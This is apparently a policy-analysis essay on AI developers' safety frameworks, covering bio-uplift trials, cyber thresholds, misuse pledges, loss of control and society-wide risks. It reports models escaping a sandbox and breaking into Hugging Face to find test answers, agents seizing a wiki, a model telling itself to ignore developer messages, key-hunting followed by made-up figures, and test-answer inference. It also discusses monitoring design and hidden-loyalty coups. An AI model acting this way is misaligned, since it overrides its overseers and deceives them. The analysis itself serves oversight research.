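The best public evidence from a laboratory is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only instruction was training in safety and in using AI.

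Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on some partial measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference was not statistically significant either. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

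Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they added after the trial. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have reduced a novice's chances by about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

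OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether an effect of that size is meaningful. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate is 1.3. If the internet group's success rate rose by that factor, about 9 in 100 novices would finish instead of 7, with a plausible range of 5 to 15. Two extra successes in 100 may seem negligible when considering a single would-be attacker, but not when multiplied by the deaths a pandemic could cause.

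The trial also suggests why written tests may overstate the danger. In one task, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

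None of this shows that current models are safe, because Astra came out about a year after the trial and future users may be better at getting useful answers. A company could set a clearer threshold, for example by committing to add safeguards if a model doubled novices' success in a laboratory trial. Testing for that would require a larger trial or easier tasks, because this trial could not rule out a doubling.

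OpenAI's biological tests for the Critical level are even less settled. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says the thresholds were difficult to choose. It is also retiring two older tests. In one, some unfinished versions of the model inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test software.

### What a Critical rating set in motion

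Astra also shows what can happen when a model reaches a threshold. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI's Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities (2026)* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before confirming that rating on 1 September, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

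To reach that rating, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without giving it technical guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more qualified result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one success that involved a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold requires success against many "hardened" systems, the rating depends partly on which targets count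 as hardened. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which brought more work and delay.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it gave different customers different levels of access. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to build a working demonstration of a security exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders, in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced security work before expanding the programme. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests when an account looks risky, and can suspend or ban the user.

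Outsiders also tested the safeguards. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. SecureBio's results on biology were less reassuring. Astra refused 83% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for its predecessor. In OpenAI's own test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests. The two sets of requests differ, and SecureBio has noted that when a model does answer, the risk varies considerably from one answer to another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the refusals were almost perfect.

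OpenAI did not follow its framework exactly. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, although the rule for a Critical model calls for a halt. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not finished doing so when Astra reached that level. The 2025 version sets a standard for High safeguards but none for Critical, so outsiders had no written standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

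Despite these gaps, the Critical rating changed how OpenAI trained, protected and released the model, whereas exceptional skill at fraud would not have triggered any of these changes.

### Fraud, sexual images and elections

One of OpenAI's catastrophic cyber scenarios is an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. If a criminal used a model to empty pensioners' savings accounts one at a time, the harm would be far below that level, and below the severity threshold described earlier.

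Companies address this kind of misuse through usage policies and tests. *OpenAI's Safety overview (2026)* says Astra handles requests to help with fraud more safely than its predecessor. OpenAI also tests for sexual content, including content involving children. In September, it released the smaller GPT-6 Luna even though the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test concerning children. OpenAI said the drop was not statistically significant. The release may have been reasonable, since the test consists of difficult cases and OpenAI runs it without its other safeguards. But the Preparedness Framework sets no minimum score on this test for release.

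Three pledges from 2024 deal with such misuse more directly.

| Pledge | Signatories include | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| Munich elections accord, February | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X | Work on detecting and labelling deceptive election content, respond to it, and tell the public about these efforts |
| Child-safety principles from the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human, April | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI | Keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, test models for it, and report on progress |
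| White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, September | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI | Choose training data responsibly, test models against producing such images, and remove nude images from training data where appropriate |

The promises about training data can protect people where a usage policy cannot, because a model that was never trained on abusive images is less able to produce them, even after someone has downloaded it and removed its refusals.

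Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies have kept these promises, because none of the three pledges gives an independent body the power to check compliance or impose a penalty. The best evidence concerns labelling, which is in both the elections accord and the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues, whose scores appear in the previous section, found that companies had the best record on that commitment. A label can help a voter who comes across a faked speech, but it does much less for a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her, since they may all know that it is fake. The elections accord also covered only 2024, so it did not apply to the American midterm elections of 2026.

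Harm of this kind continued after the pledges. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts after the thefts. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing by its Grok model after users had made sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. xAI was not among the original signatories of the child-safety principles or the image-abuse commitments. xAI's framework set a release limit for questions about biology and chemistry but had no similar limit for sexual images.

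### Do usage policies and criminal law fill the gap?

A company could reply, with some justification, that its usage policy already forbids all of this and that most of it is a crime. Capability thresholds are most useful for dangerous abilities that models do not yet have, but models have been able to write convincing scam letters for years. Because this kind of misuse is common, companies can also improve their defences by studying real cases, which they cannot do for a biological attack that has never happened.

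Companies have addressed biological weapons and hacking in their voluntary commitments even though both are already crimes. Criminal law mostly deals with offenders after the harm is done. In the United States, for example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require developers to test whether their models can produce such images.

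A usage policy is weak in a different way because it mainly binds the customer. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but it does not promise to prevent any particular share of abuse. Closing accounts also does not stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

Companies could make a firmer promise with methods they already use. OpenAI measures how safely its models respond to requests involving fraud or sexual content. A company could set a limit like xAI's for common misuse and promise not to release a model that exceeds it. For a downloadable model, the test would also have to cover versions whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed.

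## How far is loss of control covered?

Most company commitments on loss of control only name the risk, or describe levels of danger without tying specific safeguards to them. The main exception is commitments on AI that improves itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI has since added more safeguards against loss of control than its frameworks had called for, but it has said much less about what model behavior would require it to stop training or using the model.

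### How companies write the risk down

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI divided it into three parts and kept only self-improvement among its tracked risks. Self-replication and long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long harmful task without human direction, became research categories. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for closer tracking.

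Even for self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks, its framework addresses loss of control only at the Critical threshold. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower threshold, High, the framework requires only stronger security, which mainly protects the model from intruders. OpenAI lists safeguards against a misaligned model at only one High threshold, the one for cybersecurity.

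OpenAI also defined self-replication narrowly. The category covers a model that survives, copies itself and gathers resources without using any ability that OpenAI tracks in another category. A model that copied itself by hacking into a server would come under cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting one danger twice, but OpenAI would then judge such a model mainly by how well it hacks, even though it may be more worrying that the model acted without being asked.

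The governance document that OpenAI published in May 2026 gives loss of control its own heading and three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
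| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

These are thresholds of a kind, but OpenAI calls all of them exploratory except those for self-improvement, and it doesn't say which safeguards a model needs at each tier. The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight.

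Google DeepMind's two levels for misalignment concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out that an intermediate step, such as hiding an action from its overseers, would help it reach a goal. Stelling and colleagues found that the company was still researching what to do about a model at the second level. Google DeepMind also declined to specify how much misalignment risk it would accept because, it said, the levels were only illustrations.

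xAI and Meta offered less in the frameworks that SaferAI assessed. xAI called loss of control one of the most salient AI risks in the public's mind, yet it stated an unacceptable level of harm only for weapons and cyberterrorism. Its tests of honesty and flattery might catch a model that lies when someone asks it a question. They say less about a model that breaks a rule halfway through a job. Meta had no entry for loss of control, although it recognised that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. That problem would affect Meta's thresholds for weapons as well.

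In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set a threshold for automated AI research. It also said it intended to develop ways to show that more capable models would be safe, but gave no details of how. The company has since rewritten the policy.

### Why a tendency is harder to test than an ability

SaferAI scored companies on their assurance processes, which are ways to produce positive evidence that a model is safe when security and refusals are no longer enough. Assurance processes were the weakest of all the types of safeguard that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

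| What SaferAI looked for | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| A stated standard that the evidence must meet | OpenAI, 50% | Google DeepMind 25%; eight companies 0% |
| A plan to develop these methods | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 25% | Few companies describe one |
| Evidence that the methods meet the standard | OpenAI, 50% | All eleven other companies at 10% or below |
| The assumptions behind the methods | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten companies at 10% or below |
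| Overall score for these safeguards | OpenAI, 30% | 0% to 22%, with a median of 6% for all twelve |

OpenAI earned its scores by listing five claims that it might make about a High model:

- the model cannot carry out the harmful task alone
- its values keep it from causing harm, even in new situations
- it follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop the harm
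- it lacks the access or permissions that it would need

Stelling and colleagues object that these describe desirable behaviour but set no measurable standard. OpenAI suggests some checks in an appendix. To test oversight, for instance, staff could train a deliberately hostile agent and see whether the monitors catch it. But the company calls its examples illustrative and doesn't commit to using them.

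Companies can test whether a model has an ability, such as finding security flaws, by asking the model to use it. They learn much less this way about the model's tendency to misbehave when nobody has asked it to. A model might break a rule only after days of failed attempts at a task, or only when it finds a password that someone left in a file. Testers have to recreate such conditions without knowing in advance which ones matter.

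Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to evade its controls in one of every 10,000 long tasks. A test of 1,000 similar tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing this behaviour, and a company that then ran a million tasks should expect around 100 attempts. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and then a larger test wouldn't help much.

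These difficulties affect some arguments for safety more than others. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments a developer can make, which are that the model is unable to do the harm, that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, and that it is unlikely to try. The first gets harder to make as models improve, and the third depends on measuring a tendency. But a company can test the second directly by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often the safeguards fail, as OpenAI's hostile-agent exercise would. So the difficulty of measuring misalignment is a good reason for having no misalignment thresholds, but not for having no standard for how well the monitoring must work.

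### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics, including the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said that this rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Nolan (2026) reports both positions in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

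The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the 2025 framework. For each threshold, one column describes the risks and the next lists safeguards. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The risk column describes two dangers, that criminals could carry out many more attacks and that a model could get past OpenAI's own monitoring and sandboxes. OpenAI introduces the second with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

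OpenAI's reading ties the safeguard to the second danger, so the condition on that danger also applies to the safeguard. The heading of the safeguards column supports this reading, since it describes the safeguards as "risk-specific". So does a separate table, where OpenAI asks for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in a tracked area. The critics could reply that the requirement is already limited to large-scale internal deployment, and that OpenAI could have written a second limit if it had wanted one.

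The critics have a better argument in the appendix, where OpenAI lists claims that can satisfy the requirement. The first is that the model cannot act autonomously, and OpenAI suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. No company could ever use that claim if the requirement applied only to models that had already shown long-range autonomy. The appendix makes more sense if every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the safeguards, and showing that a model lacks autonomy is one way to meet the requirement.

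Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods, while under OpenAI's reading it was enough that nobody had shown that the model could. OpenAI had been more cautious about biology, where it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. The framework has no outside body to settle such disputes, so OpenAI's reading prevails.

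### The Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got out of their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target. Early reports said they were looking for the answers to the test, and they gained access to a limited amount of private data.

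The break-in fits OpenAI's definition of loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. It fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage that the governance document uses to describe a catastrophe, so it was a fairly low-harm test of which promises apply when a model escapes during internal work.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so the misalignment safeguards at issue in February were relevant again, and the Midas Project's founder asked where they were. This time the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue that they lacked autonomy. It could still argue that an evaluation isn't a "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that the framework does not define.

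The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it allows the company to assess a model partway through development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. But that early assessment gives little protection when the forecast is wrong, and OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the unreleased model that escaped.

The framework's firmest rule for unreleased models is the halt at the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model appeared to have met that threshold, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. The Midas Project's founder also thought a plain reading pointed to Critical, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws involved in July might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about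 the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

OpenAI has since called Astra its first Critical model, which implies that it never gave that rating to the models that escaped. Astra had no part in the break-in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The break-in, the most damaging act by any OpenAI model up to that point, therefore seems to have triggered no capability threshold. The thresholds measure what a model can do, and a moderately capable model can still do something its developer never authorised. The framework does require OpenAI to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds evidence that they are not working. However, it sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify what should happen to the model in the meantime.

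The isolation was in place but failed, and the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI had described the missing safeguard well in 2025. Its appendix suggests using an AI monitor to supervise an agent's actions, and it lists an attempt to escape a container as evidence that a model isn't reliably following instructions. If OpenAI had required this monitoring for every test of a High model, critics could have pointed to a clear breach.

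The incident also shows a weakness in the governance document's tiers. A model reaches the second tier partly by being able to evade monitoring reliably, but in July a model could escape without that skill because nobody was monitoring it. A tier based on that skill doesn't cover cases where the developer forgets to monitor the model.

The test was part of OpenAI's work on misuse. Under the framework, staff are to measure how much a model could help a criminal by testing a version that almost never refuses. This is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves a capable agent with fewer restraints. A company that commits to this kind of test therefore also needs to commit to how it will contain the model.

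### What OpenAI promised next

In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring new monitoring classifiers for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text that the model reads or writes) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to an if-then rule for loss of control outside self-improvement, because it sets a capability level, a safeguard and a time limit.

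Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system's several layers. When the classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, other models review the agent's reasoning and tool use. Another set of agents can then read the full record and decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Monitoring evaluations matters most because the July models escaped during evaluations.

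OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. The security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after the incident and knew what to look for. An incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training got limited internet access despite the new isolation, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so this time people found out while the run was still going.

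OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November account. No published threshold required this pause, so if OpenAI chose a shorter one after the next escape, outsiders would have no published commitment to cite against it.

In its November account, OpenAI also says that its frontier training environments will no longer connect to the live internet, and that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The stop control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own. Both safeguards are specific enough for an auditor to check, but they apply best to training, where a model can do most of its work in isolation. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to the internet,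 Slack and the company's code, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September could close the largest remaining gap, because a developer would need it before continuing a frontier training run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power while each new level of ability brings surprises. Requiring the documentation would constrain a company in a hurry, but how much depends on who can reject it and on what grounds. OpenAI has not yet published the framework that might settle this.

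OpenAI's disclosure scheme of 16 September gives outsiders some evidence of unintended model behaviour but does not directly prevent it. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide what to do with it. If a case is ready, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complicated cases can take longer, especially those involving other organisations. The scheme covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. A case need not have caused any harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

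OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under its commitment to disclose misbehaviour regularly, the first reason would no longer be enough to withhold such an episode, but the second might be, since OpenAI's staff still choose what to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

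OpenAI published six cases with the scheme. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family summarised its own work so that it could continue later, and added instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another model that looked for other people's exposed access keys while trying to find some earnings figures, then made the figures up. Both models deceived without a tester prompting them, which goes beyond the kind of deception described in the first of OpenAI's three tiers. But OpenAI caught them, so they don't clearly belong in the second tier either, and the tiers have no obvious place for unprompted deception that gets detected.

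These reports are useful examples, but OpenAI itself warns that they don't show how common the behaviour is. To show that, the company would have to publish how many tasks it monitored and how many produced an incident. It could then also use that rate to set the missing threshold. For example, it could promise to stop a training run if attempts to evade oversight rose above a stated number per million tasks. The number would be somewhat arbitrary at first, and a model that learned to hide its attempts would seem to improve, but outsiders would know in advance how many attempts OpenAI considered too many.

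### Anthropic and the White House Accord

OpenAI lost control of models under test. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported such incidents, in some cases months after they happened. OpenAI hopes the rest of the industry will adopt similar standards for disclosure.

Anthropic's main public response was a plan from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the whole field down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI said it would match that commitment. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a written framework misses, such as monitoring that somebody has left switched off. But unless Anthropic also says which findings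 would stop a training run, it can continue one after the evaluators report a problem.

OpenAI has since promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards and to argue for international rules on keeping AI under human control. It wants those rules to settle when development should slow or stop. Its own documents leave that question most open, and so far it has promised only to advocate for an answer.

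The most demanding commitment is the White House Accord's promise on unintended hacking, which makes no exception for testing. If the July break-in had happened after 29 September, it would have been hard to describe as anything but a breach of that promise. The Accord also goes beyond naming the risk by including monitoring and an outside audit, but it doesn't say how well the monitoring has to work or what a company must do after a break-in. The minimum standards due in January 2027 could specify both, for instance by limiting the time between an escape and an alert and requiring the developer to stop the affected run until it has found the cause.

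## Why are society-wide effects mostly left out?

A safety framework governs one company's decisions about its own models, while effects such as job loss come from many models and thousands of employers. This is the best reason for leaving society-wide effects out, but it applies to some effects more than others. A company designs its own chatbot and could set a limit on how many users come to depend on it. Companies have instead published data on how people use their models and added protections for teenagers, neither of which limits what they can release.

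### Job loss

Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and new kinds of work have usually appeared. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could break this pattern. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. A system that can do almost any mental task could take over the new work too.

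Employers would have strong reasons to use such a system. A person takes years to train, but a developer can copy a model for the cost of the computing power. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that don't apply to software. An employer that kept its staff anyway might lose business to one that didn't. The damage could start before the models are good enough, because if people and firms expect AI to take over a skill, people have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it.

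No company framework has a threshold for job loss. Even the thresholds for automated AI research exist because it could produce dangerous models, not because researchers might lose their jobs.

On jobs, companies mostly offer data. Besides the New Delhi pledge on usage data, there is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts queries to Claude by work task and estimates how often people have Claude do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. Anthropic released editions in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026. Outside economists already use the figures, but publishing them doesn't commit Anthropic to do anything if they show that Claude is replacing workers.

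### Concentration of power

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people have influence beyond their votes because companies and governments need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, more of the income would go to its owners. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

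Power could also concentrate much faster. In a 2025 report on *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then pass it on to the models it helped create. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

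No framework sets a threshold for any of this. The closest safeguards protect model weights. OpenAI, for instance, lists multi-person approval and detailed logs among its controls on access to unreleased weights. These controls could stop a rogue employee but would do less to stop a chief executive with the authority to change them. The board committees and outside auditors that the White House Accord requires might do more, if the auditors ask who can give a model its instructions.

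### Damage to shared information

People depend on others for most of what they know. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in producing culture as well as in paid work. If machines write most of what people read, readers may find it harder to tell whether anyone witnessed an event or checked a claim, even if no one is trying to deceive them. They may then stop believing true reports too.

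The framework entries on manipulation don't cover the effects of millions of people publishing careless AI-written articles. OpenAI's entry, for instance, is about strategic campaigns, whereas these people aren't following a shared strategy.

Companies have a fairly good record on labelling, which is the weaker promise. However, the 2023 White House commitment covered only audio and images, not text. A label also can't show whether a picture's caption is true, because it shows only where the picture came from.

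### Dependence on AI

Dependence on AI can be practical or emotional. People who let a model do all their writing get less practice and may become worse at spotting its mistakes. Others may rely on a chatbot for comfort so often that they stop turning to friends. Franklin found almost no coverage of safeguards against the loss of human skills in any of the 21 texts he scored.

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues, so even rare problems can affect many people. OpenAI figures from October 2025, cited by the Cyberbullying Research Center, show that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week (about 0.07% of 800 million) showed signs consistent with psychosis or mania, and more than 1.2 million (about 0.15%) discussed suicide. The figures measure distress rather than dependence, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused it. But they do show that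 a company can count worrying signs in its users' conversations.

No framework sets a limit on such signs. The most concrete promises are for teenagers. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made safety policies that other developers can use with one of its open models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argued that teenagers should have access to AI, but with protections designed for them.

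ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, followed on 18 August. It starts automatically for users known or suspected to be teenagers. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, list its main changes as more study tools, stronger content safeguards, more parental controls and notifications, and limits on how far ChatGPT can imitate a human. Writing for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, they support a separate experience for minors but say OpenAI still has to show that its protections work. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) also warns that age prediction has limits. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would not get the protections automatically. OpenAI announced further protections for teenagers on 30 October.

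The limit on the chatbot pretending to be human is the protection most relevant to emotional dependence, but it is part of the version for teenagers. An isolated 40-year-old could become just as attached. These protections are also product features rather than conditions for releasing a model, so OpenAI's safety framework would not require the company to hold back a new model that made users more dependent.

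### Why a threshold fits these effects badly

Suppose 5,000 firms, each with 1,000 employees, start using the same new model. Each finds it can manage with 2% fewer staff and cuts 20 jobs. Together, they cut 100,000 jobs. If each job paid $60,000 a year, the workers lose $6 billion in annual pay.

That is six times the $1 billion limit in OpenAI's governance framework. But the limit, like the alternative one of 50 deaths, applies to a single incident. The largest incident here is one firm's decision to cut 20 jobs, which costs its workers $1.2 million a year, less than an eight-hundredth of the limit. It isn't clear that lost pay would count as a loss. The limit is only one example within a broader definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could still have included job loss, but the framework's four risks don't include it.

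A lower limit wouldn't help much. OpenAI would have to set it at about $1 million to catch one firm's decision, and many ordinary business decisions would exceed that. Holding back the model wouldn't necessarily save the jobs either, because the firms could buy a similar one from a competitor. Even a perfect test of the model's abilities could not show in advance whether each firm would use it to replace its support staff or keep them and answer more customers.

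*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a gradual loss of human control. Because the risk has no single agent or defining event, much of it has to be managed downstream, through how society adopts AI and makes sure people's needs are met.

This argument is strong for job loss and the slow decline of shared information, but much weaker for a coup, which is a distinct event and could easily kill more than 50 people. A company could commit that once a model surpasses leading experts in planning, hacking or weapons design, nobody, including the chief executive, may use it without leaving a record that the board can inspect. Dependence on chatbots also fits a threshold reasonably well, because the company controls how its chatbot behaves and could promise to change that behaviour if the share of users showing signs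 of heavy reliance rose above a stated figure. Researchers would first have to agree on the signs, and the first figure would be partly a guess, as are several of the thresholds that companies already use.

### Could slow effects be catastrophic?

Frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so a company might leave out society-wide effects because they seem less serious. Kulveit and colleagues dispute this, arguing that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they can't function without people, and that AI would gradually remove the need for people. In their milder scenario, people remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can no longer afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to human extinction.

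People could lose their influence even if no AI system disobeyed anyone and every model stayed below every threshold for loss of control. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual catastrophe include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as public resistance. Societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, so he finds it implausible that they would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the conflict itself to cause major disruption, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

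Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that firms profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the resistance would fail. Jedlička's objection therefore weakens the forecast of an unopposed decline more than the case for taking the risk seriously. People also need to know what is changing before they can organise against it, and AI companies hold some of the best early information.

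Commenters on the summary of *AI-enabled coups* raised a different objection, asking whether preventing a human takeover might make an AI takeover more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If a human takeover ruled out an AI takeover that was otherwise more than 10% likely, a coup might be the lesser evil. Replies pointed out that a coup leader would have to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the coup and so could not help supervise the AI. An attempted coup would therefore give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take over. Many of the safeguards, such as checking models for hidden loyalties and monitoring what they do, would help against both dangers.

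Another commenter asked why developers need to train models that follow every instruction, since these would be the most useful to someone planning a coup. According to the reply, companies could indeed avoid relying on such models for everyday internal work, make one only when a test requires it, and delete it afterwards. Companies could easily write that promise into a framework, and it would also reduce the risk that OpenAI took in July 2026, when it tested highly capable models with weakened safeguards.

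### Is this a company's job?

The best argument for leaving these effects to governments is that AI companies lack the authority to manage them. A company cannot set unemployment benefits, redesign schools or break up a monopoly, and few people would want one to decide how many jobs a country may lose. Franklin, who gave company frameworks very low scores on economic and societal risks, agrees that job loss calls for coordinated action across labour ministries, schools and social safety nets.

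A long list of risks could also weaken a framework. If staff had to assess every model's effects on employment, culture and friendship, they might spend less time on biological weapons risks or produce reports that nobody read. This concern is reasonable for a framework that can stop a release, but companies could still address society-wide effects in a separate document with different commitments.

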